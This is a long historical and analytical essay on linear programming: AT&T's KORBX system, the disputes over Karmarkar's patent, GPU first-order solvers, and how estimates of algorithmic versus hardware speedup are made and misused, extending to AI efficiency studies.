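AT&T began selling KORBX in 1988, after about two and a half years of development. The system cost $8.9 million, which covered the software and an Alliant computer with eight processors and 256 megabytes of memory. The first announced customer, the United States Air Force's Military Airlift Command, used it for logistics problems, including planning the evacuation of patients from a war zone to hospitals at home. The command could plan at most five days ahead with its specialised simplex code. KORBX solved a 50-day version of the problem in 10.2 hours.

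The Army tried the system on a plan for promoting and training officers. The full model was too large for commercial simplex packages, so planners had split it into five smaller models by rank. KORBX solved the whole model in 7.5 hours, and the resulting plan came 32 per cent closer to the Army's targets. Commercial airlines used KORBX to schedule crews. These cases support the claim that some organisations could now solve problems that had been out of reach, which is separate from the claimed factor of 50.

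The product still failed. AT&T sold two systems at the original price, according to Saltzman, and by about 1991 the division responsible for the product was dormant or had disbanded. AT&T then offered the software without the computer for tens of thousands to a hundred thousand dollars. By then OB1 was available, with source code free to researchers, and IBM had its own interior-point code.

### The patent and the objections to it

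AT&T filed its US patent application on 19 April 1985, eleven days before the first anniversary of Karmarkar's talk in Washington. It could not have waited much longer, because US law did not allow a patent on an invention that had been public for a year before filing. The US patent office granted patent 4,744,028 on 10 May 1988, and a European counterpart followed in 1990.

Karmarkar's patent, *Methods and apparatus for efficient resource allocation*, covers more than the projective algorithm, although Shanno describes it as specific to that algorithm. Its main flow chart uses affine scaling, and the projective map appears as a variant. Claim 16 covers any improvement in linear programming for allocating physical resources that moves only through interior points and normalises each one with respect to the constraints. This breadth made the patent more useful to AT&T, since working codes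 did not use the projective map, but also more vulnerable because of Dikin's earlier work.

Soon after the OB1 comparison, AT&T wrote to Lustig, Marsten and Shanno that it welcomed their research but that they must not sell their code, because it owned the patent on all such algorithms. Their lawyer warned them that a challenge would be expensive, so they took a licence. The arrangement proved unworkable and they closed their company, then joined CPLEX, a maker of simplex software, to write an interior-point code. CPLEX called it "barrier", a word the patent's language did not cover, and solver makers still use the name. IBM had a cross-licensing agreement with AT&T. Shanno and Saltzman report no US court ruling on whether the patent was valid.

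Many mathematicians objected that nobody should own mathematics, and the Mathematical Programming Society published a position paper against software patents. The US Supreme Court had rejected a patent on an algorithm in 1972, but in 1981 it allowed one on a process for curing rubber that used a formula. AT&T's lawyers evidently had the 1981 case in mind. The patent mentions rubber moulding as a precedent, ties its claims to the allocation of physical resources, and states that research on algorithms is "no part of the present invention".

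A second objection was that the method was not new. Fiacco and McCormick's 1968 book has a chapter on interior-point algorithms, and Shanno found that the AT&T people he dealt with seemed unaware of it. The legal scholar Andrew Chin defended the patent in 2009, arguing that the barrier method matches Karmarkar's only if one chooses the weights in a particular way, and that one would not know to choose them that way without Karmarkar's algorithm. This is a good defence of the projective algorithm's originality, but it does not justify AT&T's claim to own interior-point methods in general, and it leaves the point about Dikin unanswered.

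Supporters of patents usually argue that they lead inventors to disclose what they would otherwise keep secret. Andy Bennett of Kansas State University, whom Saltzman quotes, had "little doubt" after talking to people at Bell Labs that they would have kept the algorithm secret without patent protection. Yet Karmarkar had published the algorithm a year before AT&T filed. AT&T had withheld the details of how to make it fast, and critics complained that the patent did not reveal them either. The 1989 papers did, but outsiders had largely worked them out by then. Opponents of software patents also argued that the dispute had cut Karmarkar off from other researchers, who normally improved each other's methods by sharing them. The hostile reception at MIT suggests that secrecy had damaged his relations with them well before the patent was granted.

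### The challenge in Japan

The fullest legal test took place in Japan. Konno (1993) reported in *アルゴリズムと特許* ("Algorithms and patents") that the patent office there had reversed an earlier refusal and published the application for opposition in September 1993. Hiroshi Konno, an operations researcher at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, opposed it and lost. After the patent was registered in 1996, he and a small company asked the office to declare it invalid. The Japanese patent's scope was clear, because claim 1 explicitly describes affine scaling, adapted to variables with upper and lower limits.

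The patent office rejected the request on 15 December 1998. The Tokyo High Court's judgment, *審決取消請求事件* ("Action to annul a trial decision"), summarises the office's reasons. The office found that the invention was more than a mathematical solution because it used a processor and memory to allocate real resources quickly. It also found that the disclosure was adequate and that the invention was neither identical to the earlier work Konno cited nor obvious from it.

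Konno took the case to the High Court. In December 2000, while it was pending, the patent's new owner, Lucent Technologies, gave up all six claims. The court dismissed the suit in 2002 because the plaintiffs no longer had a legal interest in the outcome, and ordered them to pay the costs. It did not decide whether the patent had been valid. In his 2005 memoir, *OR40年* ("Forty years of operations research"), Konno suggests that the court had privately warned Lucent that it would lose unless it gave up the claims, but he presents this as a conjecture and offers no evidence.

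The US patent is usually said to have expired in April 2006, but the normal term at the time, the longer of 17 years from grant and 20 years from filing, would have ended in May 2005.

### Solvers in 2026

Users of commercial solvers no longer have to choose between simplex and barrier methods. Gurobi can run both at the same time on different processor cores, with crossover after the barrier run, and take whichever answer comes first.

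The newer alternatives are first-order methods, which avoid factorization. The best known is PDLP, which Google developed from the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). Each step adjusts the plan in response to the current prices, then adjusts the prices according to which constraints the new plan violates. This mainly requires multiplying the sparse matrix A and its transpose by vectors. PDLP needs far more steps than a barrier method, often many thousands, but graphics processors (GPUs) can spread the multiplications over thousands of small cores. HPR-LP, another recent GPU solver, uses a different first-order scheme whose steps also take little computation.

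On problems of ordinary size, the older methods are still faster and solve more problems. In *D-PDLP* (2026), researchers compared solvers on a public benchmark set maintained by Hans Mittelmann, an independent tester. The commercial solver COPT, using simplex and barrier, solved 50 problems. The GPU code cuPDLPx solved 46 and took about 2.1 times as long on average. The researchers develop a PDLP code, so they had no reason to favour COPT.

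Extremely large problems look quite different. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) compares a solver called ShardLP, running on NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with published times for Google's PDLP and Gurobi on ordinary processors:

| Problem | Non-zeros in A | GPUs | ShardLP, including set-up | PDLP on CPU | Gurobi on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Match | 2.76 billion | 2 | 6 minutes | 9.3 hours | 32.4 hours |
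| Production Inventory | 500 million | 1 | 39 minutes | – | 5.8 hours |
| TSP-Gaia-10M | 476 million | 1 | 6 minutes | 3.0 hours | 28.1 hours |
| Supply Chain | 403 million | 1 | 4 minutes | 18.9 hours | 2.5 hours |

ShardLP was between 9 and about 310 times faster than Gurobi on these four problems. Much of that speedup comes from the hardware. Rothberg found that a recent GPU performs PDHG steps on large problems about 40 times faster than an eight-core processor. On the supply-chain problem, PDLP was more than seven times slower than Gurobi when both ran on ordinary processors.

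The answers are also less accurate. PDHG codes normally measure violations relative to the size of the whole problem, while the simplex method limits the violation of each constraint separately. Rothberg reports that the largest violation in a PDHG solution is on average nearly a million times as large as in a simplex solution, even when both tolerances are nominally 10⁻⁶. A PDHG solution can completely violate many constraints of the form "choose at most one of these two options" and still meet the PDHG tolerance. When he replaced the usual linear programming methods inside Gurobi's mixed-integer solver with PDHG on a GPU, the solver was usually less effective than the standard version, probably because most test problems were not very large. On some problems, though, it found good whole-number solutions much faster.

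## Linear programming as evidence on algorithms and hardware

The timings of KORBX against MINOS compared rival programs at one date. To measure progress over time, researchers run old and new versions of a solver on the same machine and the same problems, and take the ratio of the running times as the algorithmic speedup. They estimate the hardware speedup by running one program on an old machine and a new one, then multiply the two speedups to get the total. If new software is 10 times faster on the same machine, and a new machine runs the same software 20 times faster, the total speedup is 200 times.

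Multiplying the software and hardware speedups assumes that the new software would have had the same advantage on the old machine, which is often false. First-order methods such as PDLP can look worse than older methods on ordinary processors but still beat them on very large problems when run on GPUs. There is no clean way to divide such a gain between the algorithm and the chip.

### Bixby's measurements, 1988–2004

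The best-known figures for linear programming come from Robert Bixby, who co-founded CPLEX and later led Gurobi, and so had a commercial interest in showing rapid progress. His *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms became about 3,300 times faster and machines about 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of 5.28 million. (The paper misprints the product as 3300 · 2000.) That is about 66 per cent a year for algorithms and 59 per cent for machines. Bixby calls the algorithmic gain "far in excess" of the hardware gain, but the difference is one extra doubling in sixteen years.

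No single test covered the whole period, so Bixby combined several. Bixby and Rothberg (2003) describe the largest in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*. It used 680 real linear programs, with a limit of four days each. To compare two methods, they computed the ratio of running times for each problem and took the geometric mean of the ratios. Speedups of 1, 10 and 100 have a geometric mean of 10, whereas their ordinary average is 37, mostly because of the largest speedup.

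The figure of 3,300 compares the primal simplex method (Dantzig's original version) in 1988 with the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier on each problem in 2004, so it does not measure the speedup of a single algorithm. The barrier times include crossover. To get the full benefit, a user must guess the best method in advance or run all three at once.

Bixby and Rothberg's earlier figures, speedups of 2,360 times from algorithms and 800 times from machines between 1988 and 2002, allow a rough estimate of what barrier methods contributed. Using the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier was 7.5 times faster than using primal simplex alone, so primal simplex must have become about 315 times faster. Dual simplex was 2.6 times faster than primal, so adding barrier to the choice contributed a factor of at most 2.9 (7.5/2.6). It contributed at least 1.2, because barrier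 was 1.2 times faster than the best simplex method. These bounds are approximate because the comparisons may not cover the same problems as the overall figure. In Bixby's later version of the slides, which restricts the comparisons to models with at least 50,000 constraints, dual simplex is slightly ahead of barrier.

Most of the measured progress came from better simplex codes. Karmarkar's work probably contributed more indirectly than it did directly through barrier methods, since Bixby credits it with reviving interest in the simplex method and, to a degree, with the early development of CPLEX.

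Bixby's 2022 slides on the history of linear programming describe a late-1980s airline problem of assigning aircraft to flights, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. CPLEX 1.0 ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding even a feasible plan. John Gregory of Cray solved the problem in 20 minutes with the barrier code OB1 and recommended giving up on simplex. Bixby's team instead wrote a dual simplex code with a better rule for choosing edges, steepest edge, which compares improvement per unit of distance travelled. On a later workstation, CPLEX 3.0 took 27,765 seconds with primal simplex, 1,400 with barrier and 273 with the new dual simplex.

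Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004. In his 2022 slides, he reported no significant improvement until about 2015, followed by a gain of about 3 times over seven years for simplex methods on large models.

### From 82 years to one minute

In 2010 *Designing a Digital Future*, a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), used linear programming to support a much broader claim in a sidebar headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the term loosely for hardware progress in general. The sidebar, which *Algorithms vs Moore's Law* (2015) quotes, takes its main example from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years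 to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about one minute in 2003.

The arithmetic is correct. Reducing the solution time from 82 years to one minute is a speedup of about 43 million, which PCAST divides into a factor of 1,000 for processors and 43,000 for algorithms. Over fifteen years, that means algorithms doubled in speed each year on average, while hardware became 58 per cent faster each year.

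The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, almost certainly from an experiment in Bixby (2015), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, using a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, an algorithmic speedup of about 43,500 times over the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower computers of 1988 gives about 82 years.

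The factor of 43,000 was therefore measured, while the 1,000 is a general allowance for faster hardware. The scenario is also artificial, because a 1988 computer probably would not have had enough memory for the model. Even in 1999, the largest linear program that Bixby's test machine could handle had only slightly more variables than the model.

A single model chosen afterwards is weak evidence of typical progress. The speedup on the planning model was about 13 times Bixby's average of 3,300, although that average covers a slightly longer period and allows a choice of three algorithms. The planning model's speedup also did not come from interior-point methods, since the algorithm used was Dantzig's primal simplex, according to Bixby's slides.

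According to StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011), PCAST's sidebar also lists speech recognition, translation and chess as areas of great progress, but PCAST concedes there that the improvement is "difficult to quantify". Edward Lazowska, who co-chaired the working group behind the report, went further in remarks reproduced in the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011). He cited language understanding, speech recognition and computer vision as evidence that the same was true of AI, but gave no measurements for those fields.

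### How the time limit changes the answer

PCAST also cited a 30,000-fold speedup for mixed-integer programs between 1991 and 2008, which closely matches the result of another of Bixby's tests. In late 2007 he ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 onwards, on 1,892 real problems and identical machines, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the one before it and multiplied the average speedups, which gave a combined speedup of more than 29,000-fold.

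The speedups in CPLEX 3.0 and 6.5 stand out. Version 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor, mainly because the dual simplex code had matured. Version 6.5, in 1998, was more than 10 times faster than version 6.0. That speedup came from ideas for solving mixed-integer programs that researchers had published over some thirty years and commercial codes had largely ignored. Bixby's team systematically added as many of them as it could.

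*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last versions, CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0, directly on 1,734 mixed-integer programs and found a much lower average speedup, 67.9-fold.

The problems were not identical, but the treatment of unfinished runs can produce a large discrepancy by itself. Bixby included a problem in each comparison only if at least one of the two versions solved it, and counted an unfinished run as taking 30,000 seconds. Suppose three versions of a solver have these times:

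| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10,000 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| Problem B | unfinished | unfinished | 300 s |

From version 1 to version 2, only problem A counts, and the speedup is 100. From version 2 to version 3, the speedups are 1 for A and at least 100 for B, and counting B's as 100 gives a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives 1,000. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 100 for both problems, so the average is 100. The true average could be above 1,000, but nobody knows how long version 1 would have needed for problem B.

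Koch and colleagues show the same sensitivity in their own data. On one collection of mixed-integer programs, they measured a speedup of 37 with a one-hour time limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Penalising unfinished runs, a common practice in solver competitions, raised the figure to as high as 8,125.

### Progress since 2001

Koch and colleagues therefore calculated speedups only for problems that both old and new solvers could finish within 24 hours, and counted the others separately. They ran several commercial solvers from about 2001 and several from about 2020 on a modern eight-core desktop computer, and compared the fastest from each period on each problem. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs.

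On 33 linear programs, the 2000 version of CPLEX's barrier code ran an average of 21 times faster on the modern computer than on an 870 MHz Pentium III, with speedups on individual problems ranging from 16 to 47 times. A simplex code for network problems ran an average of 20 times faster, but keeping the modern computer's other cores busy halved the code's speed. With a hardware speedup of 20, the total speedup from hardware and algorithms is 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer programs.

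| Source | Problems | Period | Algorithms (per year) | Hardware (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby | linear programs | 1988–2004 | 3,300 (66%) | 1,600 (59%) |
| *Algorithms vs Moore's Law* | one linear program | 1988–2003 | 43,000 (104%) | 1,000 (58%) |
| Bixby | mixed-integer programs | 1991–2007 | 29,000 (90%) | – |
| Koch and colleagues | linear programs | about 2001–2020 | 9 (12%) | 20 (16%) |
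| Koch and colleagues | mixed-integer programs | about 2001–2020 | 50 (22%) | 20 (16%) |

Some of the choices behind the recent figures favour the new solvers. Developers had tuned them on some of the test problems, and many of the linear programs came from a current benchmark, which tends to include problems that are hard for current solvers. The new solvers could also use up to eight processor threads, while most of the old ones could use only one, so the "algorithmic" speedup includes some benefit from modern hardware.

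The biggest omission from the speedup estimates is the set of problems that the old solvers could not finish, and leaving these out understates progress. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard mixed-integer collection within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve these. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives 830, but Koch and colleagues warn against calling this a speedup because the old solvers never finished.

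The old linear programming codes could eventually solve all the test problems that fitted in memory. The practical advance was in the size of the problems that could be solved, and it owed much to 64-bit computers with more memory. No available code could solve a linear program with 29 million variables published in January 2008. CPLEX first solved it in 2009, taking 139 days. A large modern server later solved it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times faster, but that ratio leaves out the progress between 2008 and 2009 that first made the problem solvable.

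### Is linear programming typical?

Grace (2013) wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The report covers logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring, operations research and machine learning. She concludes that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware.

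Grace's range is most naturally read as comparing the number of doublings from algorithms with the number from hardware. On that reading, Bixby's figures for linear programming put algorithmic progress at about 110 per cent of hardware progress, and those of Koch and colleagues put it at 73 per cent. Grötschel's example gives 154 per cent, well outside the range.

Grace's section on linear optimization rests on solver makers' tests of mixed-integer programs, Grötschel's example and Bixby's figures of 3,300 and 1,600. It does not mention Karmarkar or interior-point methods. She thought Grötschel's example "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups" and noted that mixed-integer programming had attracted attention because it had improved so much. More generally, she advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic, because authors may want to advertise progress and qualities that are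 easy to measure may improve faster than those that are not. In her data on satisfiability solvers, for example, performance in competitions improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year, but surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed significantly faster progress.

Grace collected the data to inform forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. When MIRI announced the report, it said the purpose was to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics". Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. But she warned that past rates might be a poor guide, since advanced AI could be more productive at research than people and would probably attract far more investment.

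Linear programming gives more than one rate for such a forecast. Algorithms doubled in speed about every 16 months from 1988 to 2004 according to Bixby's figures, but only about every six years from 2001 to 2020 according to those of Koch and colleagues. The slower rate falls outside Grace's illustrative range.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) criticised PCAST for drawing a general conclusion from linear solvers alone. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one type of problem exactly. About half the families had improved little or not at all, but 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because a polynomial-time algorithm had replaced an exponential one.

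The results depend heavily on the size of the problem. For inputs of a thousand items, 18 per cent of algorithm families improved faster than hardware, and the median family improved by 6 per cent a year. These figures rise to 30 and 15 per cent for a million items, and to 43 and 28 per cent for a billion.

Sherry and Thompson chose algorithm families from textbooks, which at least partly avoids the selection problem in PCAST's example, but they count an advance only if it lowers the worst-case bound. By that standard, replacing the simplex method with the ellipsoid method would be an enormous improvement, even though it would make nearly every real problem slower to solve. The work that made primal simplex hundreds of times faster would not count. Their survey is good evidence that progress varies widely between problems, but it is not evidence for or against Bixby's timings.

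### From solvers to neural networks

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the idea of an algorithmic speedup to AI. They counted the arithmetic operations needed to train a network to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 that count had fallen by a factor of 44, equivalent to a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Hardware at the original pace of Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period. As with solvers, the result depends on where the test stops. AlexNet was almost at its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

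Hernandez and Brown cite Grace's survey as a precedent and extend her solver data. Under the heading "Linear programming gains were well-defined, steady, and faster than Moore's Law", they present a graph in which speed doubles every 13 months for 21 years. But the data come from Bixby's tests of mixed-integer programs, which Hernandez and Brown call "a subset of linear programming". Linear programming is actually the subset, since every linear program is a mixed-integer program in which no variable has to be a whole number.

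This mistake changes the lesson for forecasting, because mixed-integer solvers kept improving quickly after 2004 while linear programming algorithms hardly improved for a decade. Mixed-integer programming is a precedent for two decades of steady exponential progress, though there are doubts about how Bixby calculated that progress. Linear programming instead improved rapidly and then reached a long plateau. Hernandez and Brown note that Bixby had an incentive to show large gains and that they know of no related field with faster measured progress.

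Later researchers used the same kind of measure for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold total gain over the same period to particular inventions. Their small-scale experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and a survey of other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remainder came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, with transformers, the design behind modern language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation. By extrapolating to large scale, they could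 account for a 6,930-fold gain, but progress for small models had been much slower.

A simplified calculation shows why the gain can depend on scale. Suppose the old design's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the amount of computation, and the new design's in proportion to C^(−b), with b greater than a. Ignoring constants, the old design needs C^(b/a) units of computation to match the new one at C units, so the efficiency gain is C^(b/a − 1), which grows with C. If b is 20 per cent larger than a, the gain is about 16 at a million units and 250 at a trillion.

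Linear programming solvers have similarly sped up more on larger models. According to the summary by Koch and colleagues, Bixby measured an average speedup of 2.3 between 1997 and 2001 across 677 linear programs. For models with more than 500,000 constraints, the speedup was over 20.
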